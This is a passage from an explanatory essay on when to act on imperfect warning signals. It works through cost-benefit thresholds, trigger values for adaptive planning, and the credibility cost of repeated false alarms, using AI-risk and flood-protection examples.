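A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found rising variability before every known market crash it examined, along with seven strong rises that no crash followed. Its authors concluded that policymakers would need to weigh the costs and benefits before using such signals. In its simplest form, the calculation is

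act if p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C / L

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would prevent. Katz uses the same comparison to decide when replacing a forecasting model is worth the expense.

Suppose the AI team with 107 alarms can take a protective measure that costs $2 million and averts a loss of $100 million if the sign is real. The measure is worth taking when the chance that the sign is real exceeds 2%. Each alarm has a 7.5% chance of being real, so the team should act even though most of the alarms are false. Responding to all 107 would cost $214 million and avert $800 million in losses. Without the detector, the team would have to protect against all 1,000 results, which would cost $2 billion and avert only $1 billion.

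The strength of evidence needed therefore depends on the action. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* compares a suspect who shares a trait with the criminal to a person who tests positive for a deadly infectious disease. If many other people share the trait, the evidence is too weak to justify a conviction, but equally weak evidence of infection would justify quarantine.

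L counts only the loss that the action can still prevent. If the protective measure takes a year to put in place and 40% of the dangers arrive before then, it averts $60 million on average and the threshold rises to 3.3%. A slow response therefore needs stronger evidence to justify it, even though it has to start earlier than a fast one.

The team could instead investigate each alarm before acting on it. If a $100,000 investigation reliably separated real signs from harmless ones, the team would spend $10.7 million on investigations and $16 million on protection, and still avert $800 million. That is better than acting on every alarm immediately, unless more than about a quarter of the dangers arrive while the team is investigating.

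When there are several possible responses, comparing each with doing nothing can mislead. Suppose restricting access to a model costs $5 million and averts $100 million in harm, while withdrawing it costs $30 million and averts $150 million. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing if the danger is at least 20% likely. But compared with restriction, withdrawal costs an extra $25 million to avert an extra $50 million, so it is the better choice only if the danger is more than 50% likely.

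The rule is least useful for the largest risks. If a measure costs $1 billion, the threshold probability is 0.1% for a loss of $1 trillion and 0.001% for a loss of $100 trillion. No available evidence can distinguish between those probabilities, so people who disagree about AI catastrophe can apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. The rule is more useful for smaller harms, such as attacks on hospitals, whose costs and frequency people can estimate.

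### Signposts and trigger values

Planners can settle much of this before an alarm occurs. In adaptive planning, they take modest steps now, prepare larger ones, and agree on what would prompt the larger steps. A signpost is a quantity they monitor, and a trigger value is the level at which a prepared step begins. In 2018, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described how to design such a monitoring system, using the Dutch programme for flood protection and water supply as their example.

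The trigger has to come well before the danger, because the response takes time. Suppose a sea wall is safe until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and strengthening it takes 20 years. Work should start at 30 cm if the sea rises by 1 cm a year, and at 10 cm if it rises by 2 cm a year.

For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the calculation becomes

trigger = danger level / 2^((response time + reporting delay) / doubling time)

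In an invented example, hospitals need stronger defences before AI agents reach a 64-hour time horizon on hacking tasks, and installing them takes 12 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times during installation, so work should start when it reaches 8 hours. If companies publish their results four months late, the trigger should be a published horizon of 4 hours. If the doubling time is also three months, the trigger should be about 1.6 hours. Planners should therefore test how sensitive the trigger is to these assumptions and revise it when the doubling time changes.

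A statistical alarm level is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* notes that indicators of critical slowing down have no agreed reference levels. The study counted a signal when an indicator left the 95% range of its own past values. This rule identifies unusual readings but doesn't account for how long a response would take.

Planners also have to write down how sure they need to be that a quantity has crossed its trigger before they respond. For example, METR's central estimate is slightly below Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration, with roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above it. A company that responds only when the central estimate reaches two would wait, while a company following the cost rule would already act if C / L was below 40%.

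### What repeated false alarms cost

The case for acting on weak evidence is that a missed warning may lead to deaths, while an unnecessary precaution may cost a few million dollars. Boettiger and Hastings object to the usual 5% significance level because it implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed catastrophe. For most precautions against serious harm, the missed catastrophe is worse.

However, false alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next one, as American commanders' experience before Pearl Harbor suggests. Suppose each false alarm leads 5% of the remaining responders to stop responding. If the team's 107 alarms come in random order, about 11 false ones will precede the first real one, and 57% of people will still be responding. About 88 will precede the last real one, and only 1% of people will still be responding by then. The early calculation that favoured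 acting on every alarm assumed that everyone would respond each time.

The team can add this to the rule. If R is the future harm that one false alarm does to its credibility, then it should

act if p × L > C + (1 − p) × R

With a 7.5% chance of a real danger, the $2 million measure remains worthwhile as long as R is below about $6 million. A private request for more tests risks almost no credibility, so the team can make one on very weak evidence. A mistaken public call to halt a model's training could easily lead to a loss of trust worth more than $6 million, so making that call would require a higher probability of danger.

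The team can also reduce R. It can announce in advance that it expects about nine in ten alarms to be false, so that people have less reason to treat each one as a failure, and it can publish what it learned whenever it withdraws an alarm. These steps won't help much if the same companies have to pause their work every time. Each false alarm disrupts their work whether or not they expected it, so the team may have to compensate them or choose less disruptive measures.
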